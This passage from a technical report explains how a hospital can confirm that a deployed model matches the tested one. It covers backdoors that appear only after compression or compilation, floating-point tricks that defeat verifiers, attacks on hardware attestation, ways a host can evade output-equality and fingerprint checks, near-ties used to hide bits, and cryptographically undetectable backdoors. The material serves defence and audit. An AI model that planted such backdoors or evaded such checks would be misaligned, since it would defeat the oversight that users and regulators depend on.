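Adding random noise to the weights before compression can also break the attack, by pushing some weights out of their ranges. In the 2024 experiments, a small amount of noise raised the share of secure code written by the compressed Phi-2 model from 18.5% to 97.5%, with little effect on its other abilities. Ten times as much noise badly damaged its coding. The right amount differs between models, and was lower in the later tests on Llama. A newer defence, *ReQOR* (2026), examines how compression changes a model's internal numbers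 on harmless inputs and repairs those changes. It doesn't require knowledge of what the attack does.

The most direct protection is to test the compressed model. Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the exact compressed version would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. The test still has to cover the relevant behaviour, because a general translation score would not have shown that the model was confusing friends with enemies.

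### Why a proof may not cover the running network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network gives the same label to every input in a defined region, such as all pictures whose pixels differ from a given picture by no more than a set amount. Such a proof might seem safer than a test because it covers far more pictures than anyone could test.

The proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the running network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can make the guarantee false. They darkened a picture until a verifier could only just prove its label safe, then searched the region covered by the proof for a picture that the running network got wrong. They had to search separately for each of several methods PyTorch offers for the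 same calculation, because the methods round differently.

The proof shows that the correct label scores higher than any other, which means only that the gap is above zero. If rounding in the running network can shift each score by up to e, the margin rule requires a gap of more than 2e. Verifiers can also make rounding errors, which adds to the uncertainty.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a more careful verifier doesn't solve this. Even if it handles its own rounding perfectly, it still proves something about the exact network. They illustrate the difference with two sums in 64-bit arithmetic:

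- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has, and the computer drops the 1.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1. An attacker can build a similar calculation into a network and use the result as a switch. The verifier checks only the harmless setting, but a computer that adds in the other order gets the harmful one. The network can then behave however the attacker likes, without a trigger in the input. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

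They conclude that a proof has to include the order and precision of the calculations in the running system, which takes much more computation. As an alternative, both papers mention networks that avoid floating-point numbers, because rounding is easier to control in such networks. Quantization can therefore help verification, as long as the proof covers the quantized network rather than the full-precision original.

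### How realistic are these attacks?

The researchers created all of these attacks in experiments, and none of their papers reports a real victim. An attacker could instead use an ordinary backdoor, which needs only a trigger and works in whatever form the victim runs the model.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What has to happen | Would an ordinary accuracy test of the running version reveal it? |
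|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious compiler | The compiler, or an already compiled model | An input contains the trigger | No |
| Weights crafted for a compiler | The weights | The victim compiles the model, and an input contains the trigger | No |
| Weights crafted for a chip | The weights | The model runs on the chosen chip and receives the chosen input | Only if the test includes that input |
| Weights crafted for compression | The weights | The victim uses a suitable compression format | Yes, if the test covers the harmful behaviour |
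| Ordinary backdoor | The weights or the chat template | An input contains the trigger | No |

Crafting weights so that a backdoor appears only after compilation takes more work than planting an ordinary backdoor and gives the attacker the same result. The extra work helps the attacker only if somebody scans the weights for backdoors before compilation, as a public hub or a government reviewer might. The hospital, which only runs its 2,000 letters through the model, would miss both kinds of backdoor.

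Ordinary backdoors are also becoming easier to make. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents wrote backdoors directly into the weights of models that process images and text. One backdoor, in a model that screens content, still worked every time after 4-bit and 8-bit compression. In several other cases, compression removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. Adding a backdoor through the chat template takes even less skill, and the people behind the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 used that method.

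The chip attack is the least practical for most criminals, because the attacker has to know the exact input in advance and which GPUs the victim uses for testing and for live work. It might suit an insider who wants one picture to pass a filter, but that person would probably have simpler options. A malicious compiler is more powerful because one break-in could affect many models. However, the criminals who took over LiteLLM used their access to steal credentials.

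Compression is the most realistic way to carry out such an attack. Millions of people compress models or download compressed ones, the common formats are public, and the harmful behaviour needs no trigger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which develops a newer version of the attack, assumes that the attacker has no control over the model after uploading it. Attacks through compression are also the easiest of the crafted-weight attacks to catch, because the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary requests.

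### Which version should the hospital test?

The hospital should test the model as it will run on patients' letters, with the same compressed weights, compiler version, type of GPU and settings. If it will use two types of GPU, it should test the model on both. The publisher's benchmark scores for the full-precision model, or a proof about that model, can help the hospital choose a model but can't replace this test.

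Running the original version on the same letters also helps, because it shows which labels changed. If the compressed model moves 40 letters from "urgent" to "routine", a doctor can read those 40. For changes that affect only rounding, such as compilation or a new GPU, staff can record how far the scores move and apply the margin rule. A letter whose gap is less than twice the largest change is a close call. If one letter's scores move a thousand times as far as the others', that needs an explanation, even if the label stays the same.

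The test should cover more than accuracy, because the planted behaviour may have little to do with the model's main task. For a model that sorts letters, staff can check for refusals and unexpected text. If they later let it book appointments, they should also check for tool calls that nobody asked for.

None of this will reliably find a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the hospital still has to consider who supplied the weights and the compiler. It could also fine-tune the model briefly or add a little noise to the weights, which weakened several of these attacks. It would have to do this before the final test, because either step creates a new version of the model.

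## How can anyone show that the running model is the one that was tested?

Suppose the hospital has tested its compressed model with the compiler, settings and GPU it plans to use, and then pays a hosting company to run it. The company could save money by compressing the weights further, or by sending some letters to a smaller model. It could also make an honest mistake, such as upgrading the serving program without telling anyone. The hospital sees only the labels, and most of them would stay the same after any of these changes.

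No single check covers the whole stack, so the hospital needs a chain of several.

| Link | What it proves | Whom the hospital must trust | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model's files | These are the files the hospital tested | Whoever computes the hash and keeps the original value | Which files the server has loaded |
| Signature | A known party approved these files | The signer, and whoever vouches for the signer's key | That the files are safe |
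| Provenance of the build | Which source code and build service produced the serving program | The operator of the build service | That the source code is harmless |
| Attestation | Which software a protected machine loaded at launch | The chip makers, and anyone who can touch the machine | What happened after launch |
| Check of the outputs | The answers fit the tested model | Whoever runs the comparison | Differences smaller than the check's tolerance |

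### Signing what was tested

A model is a folder of files, so a hash of the weights alone does not detect a changed chat template. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool and a specification for signing whole models. The tool hashes each file in the folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, so verification fails if any listed file changes. The signature is stored in a separate file and works with any model format, including safetensors and GGUF. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025.

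A publisher can sign with an ordinary secret key, but a thief who copies the key can then sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free service that the OpenSSF tool supports, avoids long-lived keys:

1. The publisher logs in with an account, such as a company email address or an automated job on GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a newly made key to that account.
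3. The publisher's software signs the list and throws the secret key away.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where publishers can watch for signatures they didn't make.

The publisher's signature shows where the model came from, but not that the hospital tested it, so the hospital should add its own. After the final test, staff can sign a list of the model's files, the exact version of every package and all the settings. The hosting company's software can then start only if everything matches the signed list.

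Signatures, provenance records and attestation all depend on cryptography, so an attacker who broke the algorithm behind one of them could forge it. The hospital can record which algorithm each one uses and ask its suppliers how quickly they could switch to another, such as one of the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

### Where the serving program came from

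SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that OpenSSF maintains, grades provenance records by how hard they are to forge:

- **Level 1:** The developers supply a record, which they could have written by hand.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a forger has to attack the service.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of reach of the developers' own build steps. A malicious tool inside the build then can't forge the record.

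Even at level 3, a build service that compiles an attacker's source code, as LiteLLM's hijacked pipeline did, can produce an accurate record of the build. Someone still has to check that the source code identified in the record is the source code they expected.

Reproducible builds remove the need to trust one build service. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Several groups can then build the serving program separately and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Developers first have to remove small differences, such as the date that many tools write into their output. Serving programs also often compile some kernels on the server when they start, and a hash of the installed package doesn't cover those.

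If every group uses the same corrupted compiler, like the one in Ken Thompson's lecture, they will all reproduce the same backdoor. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) proposed a test for this. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler does what its source code describes, unless both compilers contain the same backdoor. Outsiders can't apply this test to much of Nvidia's compiler and driver, because the source code is secret.

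### Attestation by protected hardware

A hosting company can keep the right files on disk and run something else. To rule this out, the hospital can require a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it through the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. A check works roughly like this:

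1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
2. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so the company can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number together. The GPU signs a report on its own configuration.
4. The hospital confirms that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers. It then compares the hash with the one it expects, ideally from a reproducible build.

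The hardware measures software at launch, but the weights usually arrive later from disk, so the measured software has to check the hospital's signature on the weights before loading them. Software with a valid report can still have security holes. If it contains a flaw like the pickle flaw in older versions of vLLM, an intruder could take it over after launch without changing the recorded hash.

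Protection slows the model modestly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection lowered throughput by 2.9%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The limited choice of hardware is a bigger obstacle. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this method ties the hospital to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

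With attestation, the hospital has to trust the chip makers instead of the hosting company, and several attacks have shown how that trust can be misplaced. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works correctly. It excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connection or swapping the GPU.

Researchers disclosed two such attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both place a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current chips, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. In TEE.fail, the attacker looks for these repetitions and infers secrets from them. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to one physical location in memory. A complete fix requires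 changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that attackers can use TEE.fail to extract the key that certifies attestation reports on Intel machines. Someone with that key could vouch for software that isn't running. The GPU doesn't provide independent protection, because the virtual machine on the processor fully controls the GPU's configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) therefore counts the virtual machine as a critical part of what users must trust.

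*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. That helps if the hospital fears intruders, but here the hospital wants to check the company that owns the building, and that company could take as long as it needed to attack the machine.

Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. AMD uses this secret and the firmware version to derive the key that signs attestation reports, so an attacker who has the secret can sign a report that lists the firmware as fully up to date, whether or not it is.

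### Testing the answers from outside

If the company offers no attestation, the hospital can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only text. They collected answers to 25 prompts from both models, ten per prompt on average, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. The test statistic is

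D = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2 · A(P, Q)

P is the trusted copy and Q is the company's service. A is the average number of matching positions between two answers drawn from the models in brackets. If answers from the same source match each other more often than they match answers from the other source, D is greater than zero.

Suppose that, for a borderline letter, the trusted copy answers "urgent" 90% of the time and "soon" 10%, while the company's model gives 70% and 30%. Then A(P, P) is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, A(Q, Q) is 0.58 and A(P, Q) is 0.66, so D is 0.08. To judge whether this could be due to chance, the researchers compare D with the values they get when both sets of answers come from the trusted copy.

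The test caught a median of 77.4% of the models that Gao's team had compressed or watermarked, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The test flagged 11 of them, when fewer than one false alarm would be expected by chance. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

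A flag shows a difference but does not prove dishonesty, because an extra token at the start of each prompt could also cause one. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the company did not know about the study before publication.

A dishonest company can easily evade the test by sending only some requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a compressed version. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Detection falls this far because D shrinks with the square of the substituted share. In the borderline example, sending 20% of requests to the substitute gives "urgent" 86% of the time instead of 90%. D is then 0.2²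 × 0.08 = 0.0032, compared with 0.08 when the substitute answers every request.

Other text-based checks did no better against compression. Cai's team trained classifiers to tell original models from compressed ones by their writing, but they were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name. Benchmark scores barely change under mild compression, and a company can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Exact comparison of text failed because it found too many differences. Even at a temperature of zero, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from Cai's local copies.

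Researchers have also used such tests on companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports clear mismatches, but warns that passing the test does not certify a faithful service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts.

The hospital can make evasion harder by adding some of its own letters, for which it already knows the results, to each day's post, so that the company can't easily tell which requests are tests.

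### Recomputing part of the work

The hospital holds the weights, so it can also check individual answers by running the model over each finished answer once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company send a small fingerprint with each answer. For every 32 tokens, the company's software takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The inspector recomputes these numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least.

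TOPLOC allows for rounding with fixed limits. The main one rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatches. Each of the three hidden instructions tested produced at least 67, and a different model produced at least 125. Replacing 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit could leave every exponent unchanged, but separate limits on the numbers' remaining digits detected the change. With these limits, TOPLOC wrongly accepted or rejected no answers in the tests. However, the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was small, and the team expects to separate those reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software.

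*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model on strangers' computers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The organisers can also check only a random sample of answers, since contributors don't know which ones will be checked.

A fingerprint can't show that the model wrote the answer. A company could let a small model write the text and run the large model over it once, which is much cheaper than writing with the large model. The fingerprints would then be correct. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number g(i), multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score z(i), and picking the token with the highest total:

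z(i) + T · g(i)

If the company and the inspector use the same random seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token, as they did more than 98% of the time in the experiments. When they differ, the inspector measures how far the total for the company's token is below the total for its own. If the inspector's totals are 2.30 for "urgent", 2.28 for "soon" and 0.50 for "routine", rounding could explain why the company's answer was "soon", but not "routine".

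A single token is weak evidence, so the method averages the shortfall over many. It detected 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the KV cache alone. A second version, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

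At a temperature of zero, the model uses no random numbers, so no shared seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a company could behave honestly only at that temperature, where it expects inspections. The hospital always uses a temperature of zero, so this would not help the company. But the hospital's answers are single words and mostly clear-cut, so it would probably need far more than 300 tokens to detect compression.

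### How much room rounding leaves a cheat

Every method that accepts rounding differences will also accept deliberate changes that look like rounding. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explicitly treats any change within the error budget as noise rather than a detectable attack.

The size of the budget needed depends on what the hospital accepts as honest. When Karvonen's team ran one Qwen model through Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM, the answers changed about as much as when the team compressed the KV cache. An inspector who accepts both programs would have to accept the compression too, so the team left the Hugging Face runs out of its main results. Even without those runs, mixing two types of GPU made it hard for a simple average to separate the smallest changes to that model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, from noise. Detection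 recovered when the inspector used the same type of GPU as the company or gave more weight to rare large gaps.

Verification also depends on the number format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that BF16's rounding errors are large enough to hide deliberate changes to a model's internal numbers, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for verification. An attacker would have to work out these changes while a customer waits, but that difficulty doesn't guarantee safety. *TAO* (2025) measured typical differences between devices of only a millionth to a hundred-thousandth in each operation. With limits that tight, an attacker would have to coordinate many tiny changes to alter an answer.

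A company can exploit near-ties without that effort. Suppose the top two scores are within 0.1 of each other at one token position in a hundred. If an inspector accepts differences of that size, the company can choose freely between two tokens about ten times in a 1,000-token answer, which is enough to secretly send ten bits of information. At the hospital, the company could turn every near-tie between "urgent" and "soon" into "soon", and each letter would pass its check. Somebody would see the pattern only by counting how the near-ties were resolved over many letters. Requiring identical bits prevents this, but then both sides need kernels that round the same way.

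### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

In principle, a cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in the company or the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

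Checking can be much cheaper than computing. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a checker can pick a column of random numbers, r, and compare

A · (B · r) = C · r

This is the checksum that Lei's team used to find faulty GPUs, but with random numbers instead of ones. If the company has to hand over C before it learns r, any errors in C will cancel only by luck. Proof systems apply related random tests to the whole model, using whole numbers because rounding would break the equations.

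In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove that an answer came from a model with 13 billion parameters (*Toward Web 4.0* (2026)). Karvonen and colleagues cite a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through the model. *Sable* (2026) does the same for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. At its rate of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, proving a letter of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds. But *Sable* does not yet hide the model's weights.

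FlashProve, another 2026 system, has produced a complete zero-knowledge proof for a much larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token). This appears to be the largest model with such a proof. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only part of its computation, using proofs that were not zero-knowledge. They split one run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values passed between them, and proved five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 chunks between the first and last were wrong, the check would have a 3/161 (1.86%) chance of catching it. Catching the same fault with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits.

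The auditor has to choose the chunks after the company has committed to its numbers. If the company can work out beforehand which chunks the check will select, it can alter its false numbers slightly and try again until the selection misses them. On a small model, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Most of these systems prove that a whole-number version of the model was run, but the hospital may have tested a different version. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Lim and Yong found that the whole-number version and the original chose the same next token at only about 85% of positions. The hospital would have to validate the whole-number version and use it for patients' letters.

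Song's own system tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the floating-point computation that actually ran, within stated rounding limits. But at its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that fraction to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, which increases the work of proving. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds with a smaller set of samples.

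### Proving how a model was trained

The same question arises about the contractor who fine-tuned the hospital's model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues suggested that a trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A checker repeats the training for a few of these intervals and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. This tolerance was again the weak point. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues constructed false records that passed the check and took less work than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original paper, reported further weaknesses. Srivastava's method of logging rounding directions avoids the problem by requiring identical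 weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead certifies the outcome of training in zero knowledge. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covers took at most 131 seconds on a 512-token test, excluding the time to commit to the weights.

### When the right model has a backdoor

Even if every link holds and the hospital knows that the company runs exactly the model it tested, the model could still contain a backdoor that no test can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

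Their first construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects the model's files. The attacker adds a small check to any classifier. If certain details of an input form a valid signature on the rest of it, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. In a letter, those details might be spacing or choices between synonyms. The attacker can sign any letter with a secret key. Someone without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one, because that would require forging a signature. Testing the model on 2,000 letters, or even two billion, would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

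An expert who examined the weights might notice the added check. The second construction prevents this for some simple kinds of model, including one based on random features. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the finished model is indistinguishable from one trained without tampering, even to someone who has the weights and the training data. Repeating the training run would not expose the backdoor if the contractor supplied the random numbers, so the hospital should generate them itself. The proof for the second construction does not cover the weights of large language models, but the first construction applies to any classifier that the hospital can test only by supplying inputs and checking outputs.

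Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to weaken such backdoors without finding them. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which destroys a signature hidden in fine details. This works for data such as images, where small changes shouldn't affect the right answer. It is harder to do with a referral letter, where changing one word can make a routine case urgent.

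## What records does an auditor need, and who requires them?

Signatures, attestation and output checks can show which model is running now, but an auditor usually examines a decision long after it was made. Last December, the hospital received a family doctor's letter about a tired 34-year-old. The model labelled it routine, and doctors found cancer at an appointment eleven weeks later. A year after the letter arrived, an auditor wants to know why the system didn't mark it urgent.

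### Replaying one letter

The most direct approach is to put the letter through the same system again. To do that, the hospital needs to have kept the following:

| What to keep | In what form | What is easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | The scan, and the text that reached the model | The text, if another program converted the scan |
| The full prompt | The token numbers, in order | Anything the chat template added, such as the date |
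| The model | A hash and a copy of every file | The copy, if the publisher deletes the original |
| The software | A saved image with every package, plus the driver version | The kernels that autotuning chose |
| The chip | Type and number | The chip itself, once the hospital replaces it |
| The settings | Every value in force | Defaults that nobody set |
| The batch | How many other letters the server processed at the same time, and their lengths | All of it |
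| The output | The label and the probabilities of the top labels | The probabilities |
| The human action | Who saw the label, when, and what they did | Cases where a doctor looked and agreed |

These records need little storage. Thousands of letters share the same model, software and settings, so the hospital can save that configuration once and store its hash with each letter's record. At 400 letters a day, 1,000 tokens per letter and four bytes per token, a year of prompts takes up less than 0.6 GB.

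The number and length of the other letters in the batch affect the order in which an ordinary server adds numbers, but for most models their contents don't. The hospital can therefore log the lengths and later fill the batch with dummy text of the same lengths. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because the words in the other letters determine how many tokens each part of the model has to process. To replay one patient's letter exactly, the hospital might have to keep other patients' letters too. A batch-invariant server avoids this problem.

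The auditor may not need identical bits. Unless the stored probabilities show a near-tie, almost any chip will reproduce the label.

If a hospital rents its model from a vendor, an auditor may be unable to replay a past result. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a vendor can change the weights, system prompts and safety filters on its own schedule. The customer may not be able to see these changes, let alone reverse them a year later.

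The auditor also has to trust the log. The attacker who broke into LiteLLM in October 2026 deleted the records of the jobs that stole its engineers' tokens, and a member of staff who feared blame might do the same. A common protection is to chain the records together with a hash function, H:

h(n) = H(record(n), h(n − 1))

Each record's hash depends on the one before, so changing or removing an old record changes every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the hospital should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. An auditor can then use the chain to check that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it.

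### Explaining the label

If the replay gives "routine" with the same probabilities, the auditor has good evidence that the record is complete and that the model produced the label. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record, somebody altered it, or the hardware made an error during the original run or the replay. Neither result explains why the model produced that label.

A working replay does let the auditor experiment. She can remove a sentence from the letter and see how the probability of "urgent" changes. Sentences can affect the result jointly, so a widely used method, Shapley values, averages each sentence's effect over every order in which someone could add the sentences. Suppose the letter mentions the patient's age and the lack of any family history of cancer, and the probability of "urgent" is

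- 0.8 without either sentence,
- 0.5 with only the age,
- 0.7 with only the family history,
- 0.2 with both.

Adding the age first lowers the probability by 0.3, and adding it second lowers it by 0.5, an average of 0.4. Adding the family history first lowers the probability by 0.1, and adding it second lowers it by 0.3, an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to the whole fall of 0.6, and the age accounts for two thirds of it.

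A 20-sentence letter has about a million combinations of sentences, so in practice software tests only a sample. Many of the shortened letters are unlike anything a doctor would write. The result is useful evidence of how the model responds to edited letters, but it is not a trace of the model's computation.

The auditor could also prompt the model to explain its output, but Drapeau objects that the explanation is only more output, and that a plausible explanation can be worse than none if it makes a regulator too confident.

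An auditor who replays a single decision can miss a pattern across many. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. A quality team approved every rating because each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from the data of a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words the tool associated with danger. The hospital's auditor should likewise compare labels across clinics, age groups and months, which requires records of all the letters, not only those that led to complaints.

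### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. It can supply the model and software rows of the table, but it contains nothing about individual letters.

Two open formats are in wide use, and both now cover AI:

- SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had an AI profile since version 3.0. Its fields include the type of model, its training, its hyperparameters (the settings used in training), data preparation, limitations, performance measures, decision thresholds and energy use. A separate profile describes datasets.
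- CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has treated machine-learning models as a type of component since version 1.5. It attaches a model card, a structured description with the model's task, architecture, datasets, inputs, outputs, test results and known limitations.

Both can record hashes and the dependencies between components. Most of the AI fields are optional, so a valid file may contain little more than a name.

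Governments have therefore tried to agree on a minimum. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a general vision in June 2025 and a detailed list for AI in May 2026. The list has seven groups of fields, covering the bill of materials itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, it includes the version, the producer, a hash of the weights or other model files, and the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The system fields cover how data flows between components and how inputs are prepared (for example, the type of tokenizer).

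These fields are in addition to those for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations updated in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component and a field for the stage at which the bill was generated. The stage matters because a bill generated from source code can differ from one generated from the finished package. In October 2026, for example, LiteLLM's malicious code was in the ready-built packages but not in the accompanying source archive.

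Neither list is binding. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 group also acknowledges that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" without tools such as vulnerability scanners. With both, the hospital can check within minutes whether a newly announced PyTorch flaw affects it. Even a perfect bill would not show the temperature, the prompt or the date that the template inserted, unless somebody chose to add them.

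The best available evidence on how complete bills of materials are comes from model cards, which contain much of the same information. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Publishers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. A tool that builds a bill of materials from a model's public page can only copy what the publisher wrote there.

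### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The main duties are:

- **Documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it, has to describe the intended purpose, the hardware, the relevant software versions, the tests and later changes. Test reports need a date and a signature. The provider must keep these documents for ten years (Article 18).
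- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events that help people spot risks, detect substantial changes and monitor how it works.
- **Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26).** Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require something else.
- **Accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must reach an appropriate level of both and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions have to state its accuracy. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

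The hospital assembled its system for its own use, so it would probably count as a provider as well as a user. It may get little help from the model's publisher. The Act requires publishers of general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build on them, but exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence.

A hospital could comply with all of this and still be unable to answer the auditor. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Other systems don't have to log the full prompt or the token probabilities. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also have expired before the auditor arrived. The documents that must be kept for ten years would show which system was running, but not its inputs or outputs. Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently" but not to repeat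 their answers exactly, which is closer to statistical equivalence than to bitwise equality.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026 in most cases. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

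- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The hospital's date depends on how the law classifies its software. Sorting referral letters is not obviously emergency triage, but software that decides how soon patients see a specialist may well be a medical device, which would point to the later date. The Act largely exempts systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly, which gives owners a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Systems that public authorities use must still comply by a later deadline.

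Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a system on the Annex III list contributes to a decision that seriously affects them (Article 86). The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A replay log and a record of what the doctor did with the label would both help.

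### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, already requires reports. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event: security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on these duties, sets out the deadlines:

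1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
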